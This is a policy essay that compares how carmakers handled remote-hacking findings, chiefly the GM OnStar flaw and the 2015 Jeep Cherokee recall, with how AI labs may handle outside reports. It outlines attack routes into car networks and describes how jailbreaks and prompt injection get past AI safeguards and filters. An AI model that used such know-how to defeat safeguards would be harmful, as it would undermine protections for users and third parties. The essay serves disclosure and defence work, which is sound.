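# What carmakers' responses to remote hacking suggest about how AI labs will handle outside findings

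## Outside findings about cars and AI models

University researchers, security consultants, hobbyists and customers find some of the flaws in complex software. A flaw found by someone who does not work for the company that built the software is called an external finding. Outsiders have found many flaws in connected cars, which have a radio link, usually cellular, to their maker's servers or to the internet. Since 2010, outside researchers have shown several times that an attacker can use these links to interfere with a car remotely. Carmakers have responded with silence, lawsuits, recalls, remote fixes and reward programs. AI companies now receive external findings too, about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but their record is much shorter. The carmakers' record helps predict how AI companies will respond only to the extent that the pressures that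 influenced carmakers also apply to AI companies.

### How a flaw in a radio reaches the brakes

A modern car runs on a network of small computers called electronic control units. One controls the engine, another the brakes, and others the locks, wipers and radio. They exchange messages over shared wiring called a bus, most often a Controller Area Network. In the 2011 paper *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 of these units. Luxury cars of the time had up to 70.

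Any unit on the bus can reach any other, which makes the bus both convenient and dangerous. A brake controller acts on a correctly formed command without checking which unit sent it. In earlier work, the same group had attached their own hardware to a car's diagnostic port and found that they could engage or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics pointed out that somebody with that kind of access could simply cut the brake lines.

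That reply is unconvincing when a car has a radio link. A connected car has a telematics unit, a computer with a cellular modem that calls for help after a crash, reports mechanical trouble and lets the maker track a stolen vehicle. In the sedan that Checkoway and colleagues studied, this unit connected to every internal bus. An attacker who found a flaw in the software that handles incoming calls could run code on the unit and use it to send messages over those buses, including commands to the brakes. This is a remote exploit, an attack that needs no physical access to the car.

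Many cars have several buses, with the engine and brakes on one and the entertainment system on another. People in the industry told the researchers that carmakers usually separated the buses for bandwidth and ease of integration, not for security as the researchers had supposed. A few units connected the buses, so control of any one unit, even the CD player, was enough to take over the whole car. Over a cellular connection, the team got two cars more than 1,000 miles apart to respond to a single command, which for safety only made their audio systems chime. Four years later, Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, described a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee that gave them physical control of some of its functions.

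Nearly all the flaws found in the 2011 study occurred where code written by different organizations connected. Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and receiving a finished component, often without the source code. A carmaker that receives an outside finding may therefore be unable to read the faulty code, let alone fix it, without a supplier's help.

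### What protects a frontier model, and what counts as a flaw

Outsiders who test frontier models mostly attack their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. One layer of safeguards is trained into the model. Developers train it on human ratings of its answers, and they write attacks themselves and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, explains that this training never covers every attack because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

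Filters, another layer, are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen what goes into the main model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which one filter checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model produces it. The developer can update both as threats change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design in which the filter evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A filter that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about a tenth in one version, to a more accurate filter that uses more.

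Filters use computing power and block some harmless requests. The older Anthropic system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say these drawbacks limited its use in practice, and they reduced the refusals to 0.05%. A company that receives a report about a gap in its filters has to weigh the danger of the gap against the extra computing power needed to close it and the harmless requests that closing it would block.

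An input that gets past these layers is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. How hard it is to find one varies greatly by company. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in July 2026 and reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* that finding one cost more than a hundred times as much for the hardest model as for the easiest.

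*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. It reserves "incident" for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", and security professionals call them a "vulnerability". The definition of a flaw depends on policy, and the AI company itself writes many of the rules that determine whether a model's answer was a failure, whereas a car whose brakes a stranger can release is defective by anyone's standard. The company also decides which failures its reporting program will accept. Google, for instance, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports on three of them in its vulnerability program.

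Car hacks and jailbreaks also differ in who gets hurt. The victim of a car hack is the customer, whereas the person who jailbreaks a model is usually the customer, and any victim may never have used the model. Drivers who learn that strangers can stop their cars have good reason to complain to the maker, but few chatbot users have a comparable reason to complain about a jailbreak. Prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes an AI system act against its user's interests, is more like car hacking.

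### The life of an external finding

Security researchers customarily handle flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes later, usually after an agreed or announced period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has managed such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that publication is delayed because news of a flaw can help attackers if the people who run the product cannot yet protect themselves. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into stages, though CERT/CC notes that in practice they can come out of order or repeat.

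It begins with discovery. The finder wants access to the product and freedom to test it without a lawsuit. The company wants testers to leave its customers alone, and it does not want real attackers to pass themselves off as researchers. Car researchers have had an advantage here, because anyone can buy a car. The 2011 team bought spare telematics and media units online to replace the ones they ruined. Most frontier models run on the company's own servers, and the finder needs an account that the company can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that the leading AI companies' terms of service at that time prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. (A red team attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses before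 an adversary does.)

Finders want an obvious place to send a report and a short form to fill in, while companies want to receive it privately and with enough detail to act on. The 12 reporting systems surveyed in *FLARE-AI* handle these needs very differently. One form for OpenAI's products has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems let the finder stay anonymous. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the survey did not know that the channels existed. A report may also be mishandled if it goes to the wrong department. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. According to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, the guide warns that customer-support staff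 may overlook a report, undervalue it or leak it by accident.

Company staff triage each report, which means establishing whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is compared with everything else in the queue. The finder hopes for a prompt answer and a fair judgment of severity. The company needs to reproduce the problem, which for an AI model requires knowing the version and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms collect only the model's name. Staff also want to know whether the finder has published or is about to, but of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

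Someone who reports a flaw wants it fixed soon, but the company also has to avoid breaking anything else. A carmaker may have to wait for a supplier, test the new software on several car models, and then get it into every car on the road. An AI company that hosts its own model can change a filter on its servers and cover all users at once. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lack this advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they cannot recall the copies or guarantee that users will adopt an update.

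Someone should then check the fix, and CERT/CC gives this task to the person who reported the flaw. The company wants to close the case, while the finder wants to repeat the attack and see it fail. With ordinary software the check can be conclusive. If a car's program failed to test the length of a message and a programmer adds the test, that flaw is gone. Fixes for jailbreaks can seldom be confirmed with such certainty. When Cunningham and colleagues compared an older Anthropic filter system with a newer one, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new, about half the rate. Expert testers outside the company's bounty program later found universal jailbreaks for a further version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Fixing a model tends to make an attack rarer or harder, and the finder and the company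 can disagree in good faith about whether that is enough.

Officially, publication comes last. Finders want credit and want the public to know, while the company wants silence until the fix is in place and as little technical detail as possible afterwards. Timm and colleagues compromised by sending companies their full results before releasing a version without the operational details. Car owners often need to hear about a flaw before they will install the fix, so CERT/CC lists public awareness before deployment. With a hosted AI model, the company can install the fix first, before the public hears of the problem. It can also keep the problem quiet, and Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may share the flaw.

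### Six conditions for comparing the cases

A report can go through all these stages, or it can stop at the start because nobody reads the email. Six conditions might affect how far it gets, and the car cases differ in which of them held.

1. A visible demonstration of harm: people outside the company can watch the flaw do damage, or come close to it, as when a driver loses control of a moving car. A technical paper alone does not meet this condition.
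2. A disclosure deadline, meaning a date on which the finder will publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.
3. An authority that can order a remedy. For cars in the United States this is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order a safety recall. The maker must then notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge.
4. A means of delivering the fix. The slow way is a visit to a dealer, and the fast way is an over-the-air update, a software change that the maker sends to the car by radio.
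5. Legal protection for the finder, often called a safe harbor: a promise or rule that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban a researcher who acts in good faith. The US Department of Justice defined good-faith research in 2022 as testing solely to find or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm.
6. A staffed reporting channel, with people whose job is to read reports and act on them. The company normally publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells finders how to report and what it promises them. It may add a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports within a stated scope.

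A public demonstration, a deadline and a regulator all put pressure on a company to act. A staffed channel for reports and a delivery route for fixes matter even to a company that is eager to act, because without them it may not learn of the flaw or may have no practical way to repair it. Legal protection matters before any of these, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may never look for flaws.

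### What a comparison between industries can show

Checkoway and colleagues themselves reasoned by analogy, comparing cars to personal computers. Connecting PCs to the internet in the 1990s had exposed existing weaknesses that were previously awkward to exploit, and the PC industry made security a priority only after high-profile attacks. The researchers argued that cars were going through the same change, so carmakers should prepare even though nobody knew of a real attack. Their argument was as strong as the evidence that suddenly adding network connections was exposing weaknesses in cars too.

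A comparison of carmakers with AI companies should identify why a carmaker acted and check whether the same reason applies to the AI company. If a deadline moved a carmaker because it feared bad publicity, then a deadline should also move an AI company that fears it as much, and researchers can look for signs of that fear. Such comparisons can't produce a reliable probability. There are few well-documented car cases, and several conditions were often present at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the response. The sample is also biased, because cases are usually documented only when somebody publishes them. Little evidence remains of cases in which a carmaker quietly repaired a flaw or ignored a finder who then gave up.

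## General Motors and the OnStar flaw, 2010 to 2015

The sedan that Checkoway and colleagues studied was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, made by General Motors (GM). Its telematics unit ran OnStar, GM's connected-car service. According to *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015), GM learned of the flaw in the spring of 2010 and did not finish repairing the affected cars until early 2015. In July 2015, GM heard about another OnStar flaw and fixed it within days.

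### Taking over an Impala

Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington and Stefan Savage at UC San Diego led the work, and each university bought an Impala. The researchers first had to learn the messages the car's computers exchange. According to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Pioneering Car Cybersecurity Work*, they sent random messages to the brake controller and found a way to put it into a test mode, which let them drain the brake pressure or hold it at full. Their 2010 paper covered what an attacker could do once inside the car's network, and their 2011 paper covered ways of getting in without touching the car.

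One way to attack the car was through the dealer's workshop, where mechanics plug a device into the diagnostic port to read fault codes and load new software. Anyone on the workshop's wireless network could take over this device, and through it every car the mechanics then connected. The researchers wrote a program that did this and spread from one device to the next on its own. They also made a song file that played normally on a PC but sent commands to the car's other computers when played on the Impala's CD player.

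The researchers could break into the car over Bluetooth, the short-range radio link for hands-free calls, if the driver's phone carried a malicious app. Without such a phone, an attacker had to stay near the running car for about ten hours on average. The researchers could also break in by calling the car over the cellular network, which worked from any distance and gave the driver no sign of the call.

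Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the workshop attack took little effort to develop and the cellular one a fair amount. Every route they demonstrated gave them complete control of the car's computerized systems. Team member Karl Koscher later said they could not control the steering, which was not yet computerized in most cars of the time.

They also tested what a criminal might want to do. Their software unlocked the doors, started the engine and bypassed the anti-theft system, so that an accomplice without a key could drive the car. The accomplice drove only forward and backward because the team did not want to break the steering lock. They also recorded conversations in the cabin and tracked the car's location.

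### A private report

The researchers reported their results to GM and NHTSA. They did not name the make in either paper and set no date for revealing it. In May 2010 the public could read only about attacks that used hardware attached to the car. In answers to common questions published in UC San Diego's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), the team told owners not to be overly concerned. The attacks took great skill, and the team knew of nobody targeting cars. According to Cluley, GM already knew by then that the same researchers could get into the car remotely.

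The researchers withheld GM's name partly to give the company time to catch up and repair the cars, Menn (2016) reported for Reuters in *Top computing awards show growing importance of cybersecurity*. Koscher told Wired that the industry had not seemed ready to produce a quick fix, according to Softpedia (2015). Kohno saw the weakness as industry-wide, as he explained in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020). By that reasoning, naming one carmaker would have misled people about the others.

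GM's engineers did not believe all of the researchers' findings at first. "There's no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes," they told Savage. He said the engineers knew how the system was supposed to work, while his team knew only what the car actually did. The researchers took company representatives through the work step by step, and the University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021) credits this unthreatening manner with moving the talks in a good direction.

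NHTSA was less help because it had no computer security experts on staff, and Savage could not find anyone there who understood the problem. In 2010 the agency could not judge whether the flaw called for a recall.

### Nearly five years to a fix

GM responded to the report by repairing the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but millions of cars on the road still had the vulnerable eighth-generation unit. GM first tried to protect those cars through Verizon's network, which carried OnStar's traffic. In 2011 the two companies tried to stop the units from connecting to any internet address except GM's own servers.

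The block was a sensible idea, because in the researchers' attack the phone call only gave initial access, and the unit then downloaded the rest of the hostile software from the internet. Checkoway and colleagues had recommended restricting which destinations cars could connect to. But the block failed. Softpedia calls the failure mysterious, while WDBO's *GM took 5 years to fix a full takeover* attributes it to technical trouble between Verizon's network and the OnStar computers, and adds that GM made several attempts. The 2011 paper said that many of the specific flaws "have or will soon be addressed", but the cellular flaw in cars already sold took more than three more years to fix.

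Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates the final repair to late 2014, and Softpedia dates it to early 2015. According to GM's statement to Wired, quoted in the blog emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015), the company began sending a software update over Verizon's network in November 2014 and continued through the first months of 2015, which accounts for both dates. The fix was therefore complete in early 2015, nearly five years after the flaw was reported.

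GM sent the update without publicity. The Parallax's *Hackable software in the driver’s seat* describes GM "recalling and fixing" 4.5 million Impalas, but that does not fit GM's description of a silent remote update. It also does not fit the researchers' surprise, since they had thought only a dealer could change the software in these cars.

### Why it took so long

GM had no system for updating these cars remotely. Koscher recalled the company telling his team that it also lacked the code for some components and that the firm that made the radio's software had gone out of business. Jeff Massimilla, GM's chief product cybersecurity officer, said that GM eventually sent the update over a system not really designed for it, but he would not say how.

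The computers that took the update in 2014 were the same ones GM had installed around 2009, which weakens the technical explanation somewhat. A remote repair had probably been possible for much of that time, but GM lacked somebody who could work out how to do it and had orders to try. Massimilla more or less conceded this when he said that in 2010 the organization "was not structured optimally" for such a problem. GM had also just been through bankruptcy. Savage was forgiving, and said that carmakers lacked abilities that people take for granted with desktop computers and servers, and that in 2015 the industry still had no universal system for responding to incidents and sending out updates.

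The researchers had also put no public pressure on GM. Savage told Wired that he would reconsider that decision if he were doing the work again. Softpedia attributes a stronger change of mind to Koscher, reporting that he had come to believe carmakers fix problems promptly only when the finder goes public. UC San Diego's *Fast and Vulnerable* (2015) describes a later attack through a gadget that drivers plug into the dashboard for insurance purposes. When Savage, Koscher and two colleagues presented that attack in August 2015, they this time named every company whose flaws they had used.

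Emptywheel argues that pressure also explains when GM fixed the flaw. By November 2014, GM was in the middle of a wave of recalls after delaying repairs to faulty ignitions for years. The researchers were also demonstrating their attack for the CBS program *60 Minutes*. In February 2015, the program showed them stopping the car with the correspondent at the wheel. They had taped over the logos, but the car blog Jalopnik recognized the Impala.

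The recalls gave GM a reason to clear up old safety problems, but Emptywheel also assumes, without offering evidence, that GM knew about the broadcast in advance. GM had spent four years learning about software security and might have been ready to fix the flaw at about that time anyway. That would explain the timing equally well, and the case doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that a credible private report, a cooperative finder and a notified regulator were together not enough to get the cars fixed quickly.

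It is less clear whether publicity in 2010 would have served owners better. GM would still have had no way to update the cars remotely. It could have recalled them to dealers, and public anger might have forced it to, but that would have been slow and expensive. Attackers would also have known which cars to study. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a driver, and Savage notes in *Research Only?* that after some fifteen years of such demonstrations there is little evidence of similar attacks outside research. But as Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability* pointed out, the flaw remained open all that time to any criminal or intelligence agency that found it independently.

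### OwnStar, July 2015

On July 30, 2015, the hacker Samy Kamkar posted a video of a device he called OwnStar. Fortune (2015) reported that it intercepted traffic between OnStar's servers and RemoteLink, the phone app owners used to control their cars. The flaw was in the app, not the vehicle. The device let Kamkar do anything an OnStar operator could, such as track a car, unlock it or start its engine.

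He told GM before he went public, according to Digital Trends, and planned to present the full details at the DefCon hacker conference the following week. GM tightened the servers' checks on certificates, the digital credentials computers use to prove their identity to one another, and said it had solved the problem. But The Verge's *GM says its cars are protected against the OnStar hack* reported that the change, made within hours of publication, protected people with Android, BlackBerry and Windows phones, while iPhone owners still needed a new version of the app. Massimilla later said that GM had issued the iPhone fix within two days of hearing about the flaw. As in 2011, GM's first fix was incomplete, but this time the company quickly fixed the remaining problem.

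| | Impala flaw | OwnStar |
|---|---|---|
| GM learned of it | Spring 2010 | July 2015 |
| Location of the flaw | Software inside the car | Phone app and its link to GM's servers |
| What an attacker gained | Brakes, engine, locks, cabin microphone | Location, locks, engine start |
| Where GM made the repair | In millions of cars | On its servers and in an app update |
| Publicity | Make unnamed, no deadline | GM named, full details due within about a week |
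| GM's readiness, by its own account | Not organized for such a report | Organized for it |
| Time to a complete fix | Nearly five years | Days |

The quick repair, which Massimilla cited as proof that GM had changed, is weak evidence because nearly all the circumstances had changed too. GM could fix the flaw OwnStar exploited by changing its own servers, without updating any cars, and even a badly organized company can do that. Kamkar had also named GM publicly and was about to publish the remaining details. His video came a week after the Jeep hack, when every carmaker was watching the news. A fairer test would have been a second flaw inside the car, reported privately in 2015 by people who promised to keep the make secret.

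What GM built is better evidence of change. The University of Washington says GM hired a security team as a direct result of the research, and UC San Diego says it also appointed a vice president of product security. GM later told The Parallax that the team had 80 to 100 people, including an internal red team, and could stop a vehicle's launch. The company opened a bug bounty in 2016. NHTSA set up a cybersecurity unit with its own testing laboratory. By January 2016, Savage expected every carmaker to have remote updates or to announce them shortly because "the cost of not having it is just too great," as quoted in UC San Diego's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*.

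In August 2015 GM also wrote in support of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a bill to encourage companies to tell the government about security threats. A blogger at Emptywheel suspected that GM wanted protection from NHTSA, since the bill appeared to bar the government from acting against a company over flaws the company itself had reported. The blogger admitted not knowing how this would work in practice, and the lawyers consulted didn't know either.

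An AI company that hosts its own model is usually in the position GM was in with OwnStar, so the five-year delay is a poor guide to how long it would need to fix a flaw. The delay is more relevant to developers of open-weight models, and to any company that receives a sound report before it has anyone to handle such reports.

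## The Jeep Cherokee hack and recall of 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek gave Fiat Chrysler a publication date, set months ahead, and the certainty that the public would learn which car was vulnerable. The Impala researchers had withheld both from GM. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in July 2015, two days after a magazine article showed the pair disabling a Jeep on a highway. The company had known of the weakness for eighteen months by then, and it never accepted that the weakness was a defect.

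### From a cable to a cellular signal

Miller was a security engineer at Twitter, and Valasek worked for the security firm IOActive. In 2013 they connected a laptop by cable to a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they could make the cars brake suddenly at high speed or steer into oncoming traffic. They published their tools and the exact messages they had sent so that others could repeat the work.

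Carmakers objected, much as critics had in 2010, that the attack needed physical access. Toyota said that it and the whole industry focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the car, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure". The 2011 Impala paper had already described a wireless attack, but it did not name the car or give the full method, which probably made it easier to ignore. Miller told Scientific American that "the manufacturers blew us off because they said we required physical access", so he and Valasek decided to attack a car remotely.

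In 2014 they compared the internal networks of many models. The Jeep Cherokee was one of three that stood out because they had many entry points, a simple network and many computer-controlled functions. It also fitted their budget.

Valasek and Miller reported their findings to Fiat Chrysler as they made them. In October 2014 they told the company that a service running on the Jeep's radio was open to attack. In March 2015 they said that they could reprogram a chip in the radio to send any message to the car's other computers, and that they would present the work at the Black Hat and DEF CON hacker conferences in August. In May they reported that an attacker could reach the service over the cellular network as well as the car's own Wi-Fi, so an attack could come from anywhere in the country instead of only from near the car.

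For the demonstration, the Wired writer Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep on a highway in St. Louis. He told PBS NewsHour that the researchers remotely turned up his stereo and switched on his wipers. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) recounts that they then cut the transmission, and a semi-trailer bore down on the slowing Jeep. They later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

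### Eighteen months of warning

Much of what is known about the company's side comes from a chronology that its American arm, FCA US (2015), filed with NHTSA on July 23. The table combines this chronology with the researchers' list of dates and NHTSA's records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A hired tester finds an open port on the radio |
| July 2014 | The company begins closing the port on newly built cars |
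| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek send their first report |
| March 2015 | They tell the company about their August talks |
| May 2015 | They report that the flaw is open to cellular attack |
| July 2, 2015 | NHTSA holds a hearing on the company's handling of 23 other recalls |
| July 14 | A company committee approves a free update for cars already sold |
| July 15 | The company tells NHTSA about the plan |
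| July 16 | The company releases the update |
| July 20 | NHTSA receives the researchers' paper |
| July 21 | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| July 22–23 | Sprint tests a block on its network and extends it nationwide |
| July 23 | The company files the recall |
| July 24 | NHTSA opens a review of the recall |

The tester had found that the port accepted commands without checking who sent them, and that the radio's firewall let outside devices through by default. The radio's supplier, Harman, started on improvements at once. Six months later the carmaker was building 2015 models with the port closed, but it offered nothing to owners of the older cars until July 2015. Senator Edward Markey's office (2015) complained in a statement that the carmaker had known about the security gap for nearly nine months. He was apparently counting from the researchers' first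 report, but by the carmaker's own account it had known for twice that long.

FCA US did not say in the chronology whether the tester had reached the port over the cellular network. If the company believed until May 2015 that an attacker had to be within Wi-Fi range, its decision to fix only new cars is easier to understand. But it had a report of an open port on a radio with a cellular connection, and it or its supplier could have checked whether the port was reachable over that connection, as two outsiders later did without access to the design.

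The company released the software quietly on July 16. It sent dealers a technical service bulletin, which explains how to carry out a repair, and posted the software on a website. Owners could copy it to a USB drive and install it themselves or ask a dealer to do it. Levin reported that the company's notice to owners described a security improvement without mentioning that hackers had been able to control the car wirelessly.

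Sprint, whose network carried the cars' traffic, closed off access to the port in one market on July 22 and nationwide the next day. This was faster than any dealer could act, and owners had to do nothing. Valasek and Miller found that an attacker then had to be close to the car. The method does not always work, since GM tried a similar block in 2011 and failed. But if Sprint could test this one in a day, it could probably have done so in May, when the researchers reported the cellular route. The chronology contains no explanation for the wait.

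### What US law counts as a safety defect

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a carmaker that finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and dealers, and recall the cars. The carmaker therefore judges first whether a defect exists. If it does not act adequately, NHTSA can determine that the cars are defective, order a recall, and seek fines.

NHTSA (2016) explained how it makes that determination in a draft bulletin published the following April. The act covers defects in a vehicle's performance, construction, components and materials, and courts have also applied it to design. NHTSA regards software as vehicle equipment, so a flaw in a radio's code can be a defect in the car. The agency usually relies on a record of failures. In a 1975 case about GM wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number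 of times in normal operation, where "significant" meant little more than not trivial. NHTSA did not have to explain why the part failed.

This test is hard to apply to a hackable radio, which works normally until somebody attacks it. NHTSA says it needs a record of failures only when the cause is unknown. Once engineers know what is wrong with a piece of software, the agency considers it defective even if it has never failed on the road.

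The defect must also create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Courts consider future injuries when judging this risk. In 1977 the same court considered GM carburetors that could cause engine fires, and decided that even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries was too many. Some hazards, including loss of control of the vehicle, count as safety-related however rarely they occur.

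On that reading, NHTSA would have had a good case against the Jeep, since a stranger could disable its brakes. Fiat Chrysler could have argued that courts have required failures to come from the vehicle, not from the driver or the road, and that a hack is the hacker's doing. NHTSA thinks carmakers should foresee such attacks, just as they must foresee that some owners will neglect maintenance. The company and the agency never argued the point in court.

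### A recall without an admitted defect

On July 21, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation asked Fiat Chrysler to carry out its update campaign as a safety recall. Two days later, the company's regulations committee decided that the flaw was not a defect under the act, but that the company would conduct a recall anyway out of caution and "in the interest of protecting its customers".

In the chronology, FCA US gave its reasons for denying a defect. It said that it knew of no unlawful hack of any of its cars, no complaints and no injuries, and that Sprint's block had removed the long-range danger. The last reason depends on inconsistent dates. FCA US wrote that NHTSA had made its request despite confirmation that the block was in place, but the same document dates the request to July 21 and the first successful test of the block to July 22.

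In its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), FCA US also maintained that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. That was true of the research, since Miller and Valasek had to buy a Jeep and take it apart to design the attack, but they could then use it on other people's cars without touching them. The company was still relying on the objection about physical access that had provoked the pair into attempting a remote attack.

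The recall changed less than its size suggests, because the update was already free and the company had already planned to write to every affected owner. The company now promised to mail each owner a USB drive with the software and had to report its progress to NHTSA every quarter, and the agency could check whether the remedy worked. But the company's public offer had been smaller than its internal plan. Krisher (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*, reported that just after the Wired article the company talked of contacting the owners of 471,000 vehicles, and that documents showed regulators had urged the wider recall.

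Fiat Chrysler was in a poor position to refuse. At the hearing on July 2, NHTSA officials had described problems with 23 of its recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles. Some were for suspension parts that could make a driver lose control, and others were for Jeeps prone to deadly fires. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015) describes a settlement in which the company admitted that it had failed to provide timely remedies and to notify owners, dealers and NHTSA properly. It accepted an independent monitor for three years and a civil penalty of $105 million, then the agency's largest. It had to pay $70 million in cash and spend $20 million on improvements, and it would owe the other $15 million only if the monitor found more violations.

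None of the penalty was for the hack, although news reports often mentioned the two together. Scientific American reported that the recall followed the penalty, but NHTSA (2015), in a later amendment, dated the settlement to July 24, the day after the company filed the recall. Lawyers must have been finishing the settlement while the company's committee was deciding about the Jeep. The filings do not connect the two, but a company about to admit that it had mishandled recalls had good reason to avoid a fight over another one.

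The company was ambivalent toward the researchers. According to PBS, it told Wired that it "appreciates" their work but objected to the release of "how-to information" that might help criminals. Krisher read one of the company's statements as implying that the researchers had broken the law. Miller did not read it that way, since they had hacked a car they owned. US copyright law did not yet have an exemption for car research when they did the work. A year later, the company opened a bug bounty.

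### Getting the update into the cars

FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) contains the figures the company had to submit.

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied | Share of vehicles recalled |
|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2015 | 537,305 | 37.9% |
| January 29, 2016 | 967,732 | 68.3% |
| April 29, 2016 | 1,058,533 | 74.7% |
| July 20, 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80.1% |
| October 21, 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96.0% |
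| January 24, 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98.2% |
| July 19, 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

The final total, out of 1,416,832 vehicles, includes some that needed no remedy on inspection and some that went back into inventory. Three months after the recall began, nearly 880,000 vehicles still lacked the update. Only Sprint's block, which had taken two days to put in place, protected them from a long-range attack.

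The block also protected cars that the company had overlooked. On August 3 the company confirmed that some Jeep Renegades had the same vulnerable radio, and it issued a second recall for 7,810 of them. In a second chronology, FCA US (2015) acknowledged that Sprint had already closed the port on those cars before anyone at the company knew they were affected. A change to the network covers every car that uses it, including those missing from the maker's recall list.

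NHTSA's review covered more than the repair. In September, NHTSA (2015) wrote to the company demanding its reports on security tests of the recalled cars, its design standards and a description of how it would detect an attack. If the company did not answer fully, it could face penalties of $7,000 a day, up to $17.35 million. Miller and Valasek could not have obtained these documents by asking.

SC Media's *NHTSA closes investigation into Fiat Chrysler vehicle hack* reported that the agency closed the review on January 5, 2016, after finding that the radios Harman sold to other carmakers were not vulnerable. The agency's closing summary, reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, covers 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them submitted after the Wired article. Most complaints were about the radio, navigation or air conditioning, but three described stalled engines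 and one sudden acceleration. NHTSA could not confirm a hack in any of them.

That partly supports the company's claim that nobody had used the flaw against a driver. But a hacked car may keep no record of the intrusion, which is presumably why NHTSA asked in September what the cars could detect and store. The company had also told NHTSA as late as August 11 that it had identified no such complaints, yet it supplied 29 of the 30, and four of the 30 dated from before the article. It may not have recognized an odd radio fault as a possible hack until the agency asked it to look.

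### The test NHTSA dropped

NHTSA called the recall "an important precedent" for how it and the industry would deal with security flaws. Because the company had denied that there was a defect, the precedent left other carmakers guessing which flaws would require a recall. The draft bulletin of April 2016 was an attempt to tell them. NHTSA proposed to consider five factors:

- how long ago somebody discovered the flaw
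- how much expertise an attacker would need
- whether knowledge of the underlying system was public or restricted
- how wide a window of opportunity the attacker would have
- whether the attack required ordinary or highly specialized equipment

NHTSA's factors for judging whether a flaw is a defect conflict in the Jeep's case. Fiat Chrysler stressed that the hack had taken two experts months, which would count against calling the flaw a defect. But an attacker could have tried it at almost any time, on cars anywhere in the country, and the company had known of the open port for a year and a half. NHTSA did not say how to weigh the factors, or whether a long time since discovery made a flaw more serious or suggested that nobody was likely to exploit it. The agency was clearer about the worst cases, saying that it might treat a flaw that gave remote access to brakes, steering or acceleration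 as a defect that required a recall, even if nobody had yet carried out an attack.

Under the factor about public knowledge, a researcher who published the details of an attack would have strengthened the legal case for a recall, because publication would have made the flaw easier to exploit. This would have given researchers some leverage over carmakers, who would then have had another reason to oppose publication.

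NHTSA received 35 comments on the draft, some of which urged it to give software and security more thought. It dropped the test from the final bulletin that September, which covered only automated driving and left cybersecurity to future guidance (NHTSA, 2016). The agency maintained that security flaws were still within its authority, and it added a warning that failing to provide secure software updates could amount to a defect if it created a safety risk. Neither version had the force of law, so dropping the test did not reduce the agency's power, but it took away a way for carmakers and researchers to predict when the agency would use that power.

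### The owners' lawsuit

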